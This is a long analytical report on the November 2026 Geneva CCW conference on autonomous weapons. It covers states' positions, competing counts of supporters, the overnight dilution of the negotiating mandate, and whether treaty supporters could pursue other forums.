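Russia openly put military need first. Its delegate valued the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' "legitimate defense interests". The delegate complained that certain countries and campaigners use humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify restrictions on weapons. Jurist reports that Russia returned to this argument at the conference, citing a working paper it had submitted to the expert group in 2024.

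Israel said less about autonomous weapons. It was ready for more "constructive discussion" under a future mandate and stressed that the September report does not prejudge the nature of any agreement. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules on a short timetable.

Israel's position may stem from doubt that its enemies would obey a new treaty. In general remarks, its delegate spoke of "rogue states and terrorist groups who serve as their proxies" and said that terrorist organisations abuse international law. The delegate did not apply this argument to autonomous weapons, so the connection is an inference.

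### China, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey

China supports new rules in principle but has said little about what they should contain. In September its delegate favoured "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" that would balance security and humanitarian concerns. China also hoped that "consensus-based negotiations" would produce an acceptable mandate, referring to negotiations about the mandate rather than a treaty. The Guardian later placed China among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. That is compatible with the September speech, in which the delegate gave no deadline and did not say whether the rules should be binding.

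To explain China's position, its delegate said that countries have different security concerns and should all take part as equals. The delegate didn't discuss China's own autonomous weapons.

India opposed an early move to negotiations. It asked for a mandate with enough time to "continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner", and wanted governments to compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, which named India among the "key opponents of negotiations". India's speech supports that description on timing, but India also called the September text a strong foundation and did not reject a future instrument.

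India feared that rules could impede legitimate research and peaceful uses, and it did not want states to stigmatise new technologies. Its delegate also said that countries "inhabit different security realities", meaning that some have more dangerous neighbours than others.

Pakistan, one of those neighbours, by contrast supported negotiations. It was among the 44 states behind the November 2025 paper, which means it was ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft as it then stood. It was one of the five most active countries at the expert group's March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research. Pakistan did not speak in the September debates, and the joint paper shows only that it wanted negotiations on an instrument.

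The Guardian grouped Iran with China and Ukraine as supporting or open to a new protocol. This is evidence of Iran's general attitude, but Iran does not belong to the CCW, so it could neither block consensus on a mandate nor help to reach it.

Turkey wanted the work to continue under a new mandate. On the last day of the expert group's final session, its delegate called the agreed elements "a solid basis for carrying this work forward" but left it to the conference to define the mandate. Turkey had also insisted that the text created no new legal obligations, which is consistent with the Guardian's report that it resisted a binding law in November. Turkey also has an industry to protect, including STM, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, though its delegate did not give this as a reason.

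### Where Ukraine stood

The most direct evidence of Ukraine's position is one line in Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian. It lists Ukraine among the "European and NATO states" that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, although Ukraine is not a member of NATO. The line does not show whether Ukraine supported a protocol or was only willing to accept one, or what it wanted a protocol to contain.

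Ukraine's silence in September and its absence from the 2025 paper do not show that it opposed a treaty. The Philippines and Sri Lanka were not on the paper's list of 44 states either, yet both asked for a binding instrument in September. No government, including Ukraine, mentioned the Zaporizhzhia deaths in those debates, although Ireland referred to "concerning reports" that armies were using such systems in current wars.

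Ukraine has strong reasons to keep developing autonomous drones, because they can attack despite Russian jamming. If Ukraine gave them up and Russia did not, Ukraine would lose a means of attack without making its cities safer.

Ukraine also has reasons to want rules. Its civilians are among those at risk, and many of the European governments whose help it relies on support negotiations. Ukrainian policy reportedly prohibits fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, so a treaty with a similar restriction might require little change. Ukraine's tests in occupied Crimea suggest that this policy could change.

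Ukraine would have risked little by being willing to negotiate. Under the consensus rule it could have blocked a text that threatened its defence, and it could have declined to join a protocol that Russia rejected. The content of the rules would matter more to Ukraine. If negotiators adopted the Red Cross proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, Ukraine could still send autonomous drones against Russian tanks and air-defence systems, but neither side could lawfully use one to attack a petrol station. A ban on every weapon that chooses its own target would also prohibit the autonomous attacks on tanks and air defences.

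Ukraine could therefore support the first kind of protocol and oppose the second without contradicting itself. Its reported willingness does not show that it would join either while Russia stayed out.

### Why reports give different numbers of supporters

Reports before and during the conference put the number of supporters between 50 and 163, but each figure counts support for something different. Two come from announcements by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The others come from a joint statement, a research group and the press.

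| Number | When | Who counted | What the states supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 October | The states making the call | A strict mandate to negotiate |
| More than 70 | 4 September | Automated Decision Research | Negotiations based on the expert group's text |
| 98 | Middle of the conference | Stop Killer Robots | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |
| "Around 100" or "more than 100" | 21 November | Reuters and the Guardian | New binding rules |
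| 163 | October | The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee | A resolution on autonomous weapons |

The figure of 50 is the lowest because those states made the most specific demand. Similar joint statements had the support of 42 states in September 2025 and 47 in September 2026, so support for such appeals grew slowly.

The "more than 70" states numbered 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had also reported over 70 states, but only 66 CCW parties. Automated Decision Research counted any state that had expressed support, either alone or through a group. This helped the total rise quickly, because one speech on behalf of the CCW's African members could add many countries at once. The total grew by 26 countries in March alone.

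Some of these 76 states had not explicitly supported a binding treaty and had only agreed that the expert group's text was good enough to start negotiating from. The 76 had endorsed versions written between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the last-day cuts, so the figure does not show how many considered the weakened text sufficient. Brazil, Norway and Cuba said in September that it was.

In the campaign's headline, all 98 states support a binding instrument, while Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Jurist's looser wording could include undecided governments.

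The press figures of around 100 are probably based on the campaign's count, or a later version of it, but neither news organisation is reported to have named its source. The figures also make the support sound firmer. According to Reuters, around 100 countries wanted binding rules "within a short timeframe", but only the seven states and the 50 behind the October call are known to have proposed a timetable that short. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) makes only the safer claim that a majority favoured a legally binding agreement.

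The 163 states voted for a resolution on which every UN member could vote, including countries outside the CCW. Voting for a resolution is a much weaker commitment than signing a plan with a deadline, so the result does not necessarily mean that 163 states were ready to launch negotiations, as the Guardian interpreted it.

Automated Decision Research has recorded 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument since its monitoring began, an even broader count that rarely appeared in coverage of the conference. Both this total and the 98 concern binding rules, but the 130 may include governments that once endorsed the idea of a treaty and did not repeat their support in Geneva. It also includes some states that are not members of the CCW.

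Support for a binding instrument was weaker among the states most active at the expert group's March session. Of those 26 countries, 13 supported one, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

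## How did the conference go, and what did it decide?

The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November 2026, about ten hours late. The 128 parties agreed that the expert group will spend the next two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. They will decide only after the drafting whether it should be legally binding. The draft they started from would have committed them to negotiate a protocol, which is a treaty, but during the week "negotiate" became "elaborate" and "protocol" became "an instrument".

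The fullest account of the week is by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He also publicly criticised the talks as they happened. On Friday evening he told Reuters that the latest draft looked "designed to keep talks trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The news agencies confirm the start and end of his account and parts of the middle. He is the only source for most of the wordings that delegates discussed overnight.

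### The draft on the table

The starting text came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on autonomous weapons. On 23 October he proposed that states complete a "draft protocol" by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The seven states behind the faster plan wanted 25 days in 2027 and a finished draft that year.

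Six days later, the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed its resolution on the subject, which asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Five opponents cannot stop a resolution in the General Assembly, but any one of them could block a decision in the CCW, except North Korea, which is not a party.

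Earlier in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal and a dozen states supported the one-year plan, according to Løvold. By then, Russia had disrupted the conference over a different question.

### Russia's objection to the observers

The European Union is not a party to the CCW, although all 27 of its members are. It has attended as an observer since the first review conference in 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

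In the week before the conference, Russia tried to restrict when and how observers could speak, as Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). The parties to two of the existing protocols, on unexploded munitions and on mines, held their annual meetings on 12 and 13 November. Russia said it would accept the agendas only if all observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the slot would have to end. Both meetings ended without an agreed agenda.

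Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" on observers' statements. Germany and other EU members said the conditions would have let one delegation take over powers that belong to the president of the meeting. Britain objected that making observers wait until last "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States also opposed the conditions, disagreeing with Russia even though both countries opposed a treaty.

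Russia's remedy would have let the country under criticism decide when the criticism had gone too far, although it is reasonable to want a meeting about mines to keep to mines. The remedy would also have hurt other observers more than it hurt the EU, whose 27 members could have made the same points in their own names. The Red Cross and campaign groups, which have no member states to speak for them, would have had to wait until delegates had finished the day's debate, and a complaint about the EU could have silenced them too.

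Diplomats failed to find a compromise over the weekend. When the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni opened the conference on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

### From formal sessions to closed meetings

On the eve of the conference, Løvold warned that the five days could in theory pass without any substantive discussion. Delegates avoided this by working in closed meetings. Reuters reported that they still had to cancel some formal sessions because of Russia's objections.

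The closed meetings kept the talks on autonomous weapons going but made them harder to follow. Anyone can read what delegates said at the September meetings in UN transcripts. The closed meetings have no such record, so public accounts of the decisive days depend on drafts that journalists saw and on what participants told them.

The dispute also kept the two protocol meetings from starting. States had planned to use them to review what countries are doing to reduce the harm from mines, booby traps and unexploded munitions. Every cancelled session left the review conference less time to examine the whole convention and its five protocols.

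The CCW was already holding very little formal debate. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegations skipped the general debate, went straight to the final report and set the dates for 2026. A meeting that short only has time to approve what governments have already agreed.

The parties overcame the procedural dispute well enough to adopt a final document on 21 November, but none of the main reports on the result describes a lasting settlement on when observers may speak. The expert group will need consensus on its agenda and rules of procedure when it meets in 2027, so Russia can set the same conditions again. Russia attached a similar condition to the group's session on 31 August.

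### How the wording changed

The table shows the successive versions of the group's task. The versions from Thursday to 3:30 on Saturday are from Løvold's account.

| When | The task | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 | Commits states to writing a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Makes both the negotiations and the treaty optional |
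| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Still a treaty, but of an unclear kind |
| Around midnight | A "protocol" | An ordinary treaty again |
| Around midnight | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | Makes a treaty the default instead of the task |
| Around midnight | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Drops the default |
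| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Drops the word "binding" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Drops the negotiations and any promise of limits |

On Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which in UN drafts mark words that at least one state has not accepted. The alternative verb, "consider and formulate", came from the mandate that had just expired, according to the United Nations (2025). Choosing it again would have sent the experts back to work they had finished in September.

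Delegates also argued about what a new agreement should do. A heavily qualified sentence suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Russia holds that no additional restrictions are needed, so it could have argued at every later meeting that this condition was not met.

Løvold writes that Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" puzzled people in the building. The CCW already leaves the details to its protocols, so a framework protocol might have postponed the actual limits to another round of talks.

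Reuters saw a Friday draft in which states would "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", and reported that they would not immediately consider binding rules. The Friday version Løvold describes has nearly the same phrase about further rules, but he says it was part of a proposal for a protocol, which would be binding. Reuters may have seen a different version.

The change from "framework protocol" to "protocol" does not look like a concession, although Løvold counts it among the majority's concessions. The majority lost ground in the next versions. A "presumption of a protocol" would have required Russia and the United States to argue for anything weaker once the drafting was over. Without it, neither side would have started with an advantage. The mention of "binding" elements, which still implied that at least part of the result would be law, was gone by two in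 the morning.

The two o'clock text was close to the October resolution, in which 163 states had requested negotiations on an instrument. Russia had voted against that resolution, and it reportedly refused this text too, objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase nearly matches the full title of the treaty the delegates were meeting under, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Without "prohibitions and restrictions" in the text, the instrument could end up listing good practices and forbidding nothing.

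Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" weakened the mandate more than replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate", because what the experts have to produce matters more than the verb. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. That committee had a convention as its goal, whereas the expert group's 2022 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations. That mandate led to no agreement on new rules.

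### Who insisted on the changes

Thöni confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", but did not name them. Reuters attributed the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition and reported that negotiators spent hours overnight on a few words. Jurist reported that both Russia and the United States had prevented a treaty mandate.

There is stronger evidence that Russia opposed the text on the last night than that the United States did. Løvold blames both countries in his headline, and writes that both were gradually weakening the text by Thursday. Reuters also saw Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni as the Friday deadline approached. But every specific objection Løvold reports from the final hours came from Russia. The United States wanted a non-binding result, and may not have needed to object while Russia was doing so.

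According to talk in the corridors, the head of the Russian delegation said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator cites limits set at home to win concessions abroad, but the delegation may equally have been telling the truth. Either way, other diplomats could not persuade someone who lacked the authority to agree, and on Friday night they had little time to wait for Moscow to reconsider.

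### Why the majority gave way

Any of the states that wanted a treaty could also have blocked the final text, as Russia had blocked the one before it. They accepted it because the expert group's mandate had ended, and the group could not have met in 2027 without a new decision.

Some had said publicly that they feared this. On Friday one diplomat told Reuters that positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched". Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, urged compromise, saying "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" and that having no deal "would be terrible for the world". Brazil was one of the seven states that had asked for a treaty within a year, so Russia had good reason to expect that even the strongest supporters would accept less than that.

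In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that the CCW's consensus practice gives "disproportionate leverage" to anyone able to withhold agreement. On the last night, whoever minded failure least had the advantage. Russia wanted no new restrictions, and there would have been none if the conference had ended without a result.

But Russia also had reason to avoid a collapse in Geneva. In September it had asked for a new mandate and opposed moving the subject to any other forum, and a collapse would have encouraged such a move. The majority might therefore have kept "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions" by holding out longer, though nobody outside the Russian government can say what Russia would have accepted.

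### What the expert group has to do

The final document gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028, according to Jurist. The group will draft the provisions of an instrument and then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Thöni told AFP that the process should work out "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which can be regulated instead. This resembles the Red Cross's approach. But the reference to prohibitions and restrictions is gone, so supporters cannot cite it if Russia or another state argues for a text that only restates existing law.

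The September report is the natural starting point because the group adopted it by consensus. The chair of that month's preparatory meeting called the group's achievements "an important basis for our discussions", according to the United Nations transcript. Starting from the report would spare the experts another argument about the definition, but it would also leave them without the safeguards that negotiators had removed on the last day.

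A binding protocol would require consensus at three points. The experts must agree on the provisions and then on a recommendation about the legal form, a question they avoided for three years. All the parties must then adopt the protocol. Russia or the United States could stop the process at any of these points. If the experts have nothing to recommend by the end of 2028, extending their work will take another consensus decision.

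After adoption, a protocol no longer needs everyone's agreement. It enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it. The protocols on blinding lasers and unexploded munitions each took nearly three years from adoption to enter into force. Even if twenty states accepted it immediately, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 could not take effect before the middle of 2029.

The 2028 date is for finishing the draft, though some headlines could suggest that regulation would be in place by then. Reuters wrote of talks "aiming to regulate" killer robots by 2028. Thöni said only that the work "should be conducted" over the next two years.

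### How much time the group will have

News reports on the result give the years the new mandate covers, but not when or for how many days the group will meet. Under the old mandate, the group met for ten days a year. In 2026, those were 2 to 6 March and 31 August to 4 September.

If the group keeps to ten days, it will have 15 fewer days in 2027 than the seven states wanted. It would have 20 days over both years, compared with 30 in Schialer's plan.

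The experts needed 30 days of meetings to produce the September report, and they did not have to settle its legal status. Twenty days would be barely enough for a complete instrument. More time would help with technical subjects such as how states review a modified weapon. It would help less with the disagreement that weakened the mandate, because Russia objected on principle to negotiating.

### Was it progress?

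After the all-night session, Thöni called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and said it showed that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results". The Swiss foreign ministry called the deal a significant step forward (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also spoke of a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. But she conceded that people could view the outcome positively or negatively, because Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026.

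The main argument that the conference made progress is that the experts' task has grown from "possible measures" in 2022 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. Russia and the United States accepted the new task about three weeks after voting against a resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument. The new mandate also covers a fixed period, and a protocol remains possible. The Swiss side added that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible, which explains the result but does not strengthen it.

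Thöni had chaired the conference and Nakamitsu's office services the convention, so both had reasons to present the outcome favourably. "Concrete results" overstates the outcome, because the agreement's only definite result so far is two more years of drafting.

The Red Cross had asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and it regretted that delegates had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The Swiss government does not dispute that they failed to agree on one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate they did agree on "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were putting off the problem for two more years.

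The Future of Life Institute, a US group that campaigns on the risks of AI, was harsher. On Friday its head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir, accused a minority of states of acting "in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers". Hehir's remarks in the Reuters report include no evidence of commercial influence, and Russia's stated reasons concerned national defence and the conduct of meetings. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, called the result an "empty agreement" and said that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The CCW took up the subject in 2014, which makes 2027 the 14th year, but the experts also have to produce a text.

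Critics cite the size of the majority that wanted binding rules, the years already spent and the speed of the technology. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", is already in use and that delay puts civilians at risk. The quoted phrase also covers software that recommends targets to an officer, which the expert group's definition excludes, so even a prompt treaty based on that definition would not have covered all the uses van Rooijen had in mind.

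Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots said that states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or specified no outcome, because it would be "a meaningless waste of resources". The conference adopted such a mandate, and none of the governments that support a treaty blocked it, evidently because they thought it was worth having.

Less partisan descriptions fall between the two. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, written for law students in Lausanne, Ziegler (2026) noted that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That assessment is fair, because the experts have a more ambitious task than in 2023, but the states that oppose a treaty have kept every means of preventing one.

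The main news agency reports on the result do not mention the Zaporizhzhia deaths. The Associated Press wrote that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently had already been deployed "in some select instances". In August the agency had implied that nobody had yet used such weapons in battle. Its later wording was closer to the Ukrainian account of 6 July, but it attributed the claim to activists and did not mention the Ukrainian officers and forensic examiners who had made the claim about a particular drone.

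## Could supporters get a treaty by another route?

They could, but the treaty would probably not bind Russia, the United States or China. To avoid a forum that requires consensus, the UN General Assembly can launch negotiations by majority vote, or willing governments can hold their own treaty conference. Willing governments agreed treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and a conference set up by the General Assembly adopted one banning nuclear weapons in 2017. The first two treaties led many armies to destroy weapons they owned, but no nuclear-armed state has disarmed because of the third. By 5 December 2026, no government appeared to have announced a separate process for autonomous weapons.

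### How the two routes work

A treaty conference of willing states starts with one government inviting others and stating the goal in advance. Governments that reject the goal usually stay away or only observe. Delegates try to agree on a text but can vote if they fail. The landmine and cluster munitions conferences both allowed adoption by a two-thirds majority. The treaty takes effect once enough states ratify it. The landmine ban needed 40 ratifications and the cluster munitions ban needed 30.

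In the General Assembly, a proposal to negotiate goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. Each country has one vote and none has a veto. If the proposal passes, the UN convenes the conference and all 193 members may take part. This gives the talks more authority than a private initiative, but it also lets opponents attend and press for a weaker text.

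The Assembly can also adopt a nearly finished treaty that has been blocked in a consensus forum. In 1996 India blocked a treaty banning nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020.

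Supporters could try the same in 2028 if the CCW's expert group writes a good draft and Russia blocks it. They would need to choose the conditions for entry into force carefully. The test ban is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several refuse.

### Landmines, 1997

The landmine ban grew out of disappointment with the CCW, whose parties tightened their rules on mines in May 1996 without banning them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first drafts, delegates agreed on a text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December.

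In Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign either. If the talks had followed the CCW's rules, the United States could have blocked the treaty.

Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that produce them has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. Some evidence suggests the treaty has also affected non-members. The only known American use of an anti-personnel mine since the 1991 Gulf War was in Afghanistan in 2002. However, the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, before anyone proposed the treaty, so the ban does not explain all of this restraint. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

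Five countries that border Russia have left the treaty. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be members on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. About 160 members remain.

Ukraine's decision about the landmine ban is the closest parallel to the choice that an autonomous weapons treaty would present. The ban does not let a member at war leave before the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, although other members dispute that the treaty allows this. So even a rule against leaving in wartime may not stop a member under attack from setting a treaty aside.

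### Cluster munitions, 2008

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some fail to explode until a civilian touches them. The CCW's review conference of November 2006 ended without a mandate to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced its own process the same day. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal in Oslo. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin, and 94 signed it that December.

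The cluster munitions treaty now has about 110 members. They have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, which held nearly 1.5 million munitions containing some 179 million small bombs. Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel, Ukraine and Brazil stayed out. Brazil makes cluster munitions and objected to negotiating outside the CCW. It is now among the leading supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty, so its attitude to a separate process would be an early sign of whether one could work.

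Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The CCW continued to work on cluster munitions after the Dublin conference. By 2011 it had a draft protocol with support from the United States, Russia and China, but the draft would have banned outright only munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, many of them already in the stronger treaty, rejected it. The protocol would have covered a large part of the American stockpile, which the treaty does not cover. But it would also have given legal approval to newer munitions that the treaty's members had just banned. The CCW's parties could face a similar choice in 2028 between no rule and a weak rule that includes the main military powers.

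The 2008 cluster munitions treaty exempts munitions with fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb is heavy, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. German, French and Swedish companies make artillery shells of this kind, which use sensors to find armoured vehicles. The treaty's negotiators therefore treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. Governments that own such shells would probably want a similar exemption from any ban on autonomous weapons.

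### Nuclear weapons, 2017

The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to start negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, with 113 states in favour, 35 against and 13 abstaining. Talks began in New York three months later, and 122 states adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, cast the only vote against it. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 members.

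All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the treaty. Its members had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so there are no figures for destroyed stockpiles like those for landmines. Some banks and pension funds have cited the treaty when refusing to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed states have continued to modernise their arsenals. The treaty does give its supporters a regular occasion to press their case. At a forum held ahead of its first review conference, speakers warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

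The three bans suggest that a treaty without the major powers works best when its members own the weapon. The success of an autonomous weapons treaty would therefore depend more on whether Britain, France, Germany, Turkey and South Korea joined than on how many countries signed.

### Four years of votes at the UN

The General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Austria introduced the first two resolutions, and each resolution has been more demanding than the last. Løvold gives the committee's result for October 2026, and Stop Killer Robots gives those for the earlier years in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The votes below are listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

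| Year | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | That the CCW complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163–5–9 | No result known by 5 December |

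The full Assembly votes separately, usually in December. It adopted the 2025 resolution on 1 December, according to the UN General Assembly record. Small changes in the totals may mean little, because some countries miss one of the votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, an online forum post, attributes the full Assembly's higher total in 2024 to five states, including Botswana and Grenada, newly recorded as voting yes.

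Support in the committee was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, although the request was now for negotiations rather than a report. The opposition changed more. Computer Weekly lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents in 2023. By 2026, the United States, Israel and North Korea had replaced India, Mali and Niger.

The United States voted for the first resolution, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). By 2026, the resolution called for negotiations and Donald Trump had returned to the White House. The votes alone can't show which change mattered more.

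Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Ukraine among the states that abstained in 2024, alongside China, India, Israel and Turkey, as well as Poland and the three Baltic states, which later left the landmine ban. Ukraine's reported openness to a protocol in November 2026 may therefore be a recent change, or it may apply only to a protocol negotiated in a forum where Ukraine can object.

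If the same 163 states voted to hold negotiations in the Assembly, the talks would have far more support than the nuclear ban had in 2016. Some of them might not, because the 2026 resolution refers the work to the CCW, so a government can vote for it knowing that it or an ally can still block the result. A resolution that moved the talks to New York would remove this protection and probably lose votes.

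### The case for leaving the CCW

The main reason for supporters to leave the current negotiations is that opponents have many opportunities to refuse and have already refused several times. Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about protections against AI weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". He quotes Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, who said the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

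The procedural disputes strengthen this argument. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said that the conference ended without formally adopting its agenda or rules of procedure. In his view, a week of informal meetings deprived it of its mandate to review the convention (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A new conference could adopt its own rules on the first day, by vote if necessary.

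A separate treaty could also be much stronger. Its drafters could restore the requirements for reliability and traceability that the expert group cut in September, and could adopt the Red Cross's limits on targets. They could start from the expert group's definition, which is available to anyone. Governments have already discussed autonomous weapons in settings where no state had a veto. Austria hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024 with more than 140 states, and the UN held talks in New York the following year.

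Public opinion may also help. Løvold cites a survey by the polling company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The institute campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, so the figure is weak evidence of how hard voters would press a government that resisted. In the 1990s, campaigners against landmines could show photographs of people who had lost limbs. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are the nearest equivalent, but people outside the military find it harder to see what software did.

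### The case for staying

The main argument for staying is still that Russia, the United States and China take part in the CCW. If supporters left, the three powers could drop the subject, and supporters would lose their regular chance to question them about it.

It is also doubtful that enough militarily important states would join. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined the landmine and cluster munitions bans, but they were less supportive in Geneva this time. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

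NATO members would have a further difficulty, because they expect to fight alongside American forces that may use autonomous weapons. The cluster munitions treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing its members to take part in military operations with countries that had not joined. Drafters could copy that clause, although critics would object that it lets countries benefit from weapons they have given up.

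The choice of host could matter too. Rauf said many delegations see the European Union as "hypocritical" because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. This is Rauf's personal view, but if it is right, a process led only by Europeans might struggle to attract other countries. Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which called for a protocol within a year, would be useful partners.

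States can put off choosing between the CCW and separate talks. After 2006, many governments negotiated the cluster munitions treaty while continuing to attend the CCW. Supporters could do the same in 2027 and 2028, while the expert group works on the instrument that the November conference asked for. Preparing an alternative would also give them some leverage, because Russia wants the subject to stay in the CCW. The main drawback is that small countries with few disarmament diplomats would have to staff both sets of talks.

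### What either route could do about the Zaporizhzhia drone

A CCW protocol would need Russia's acceptance, and Russia is unlikely to accept a rule against something it is reportedly already doing. It might accept a protocol that repeated the existing ban on attacking civilian objects and included a request for states to review their weapons. Such a protocol would have added little protection for the people near the petrol station, because that ban already applied.

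A treaty among willing states could contain stricter rules, but Russia would almost certainly not join. The treaty could still ban its members from helping anyone make such weapons, as the landmine ban does for mines. That would stop a company in a member state from knowingly selling target-recognition software to Russia, though it would do little to stop sales of ordinary computers.

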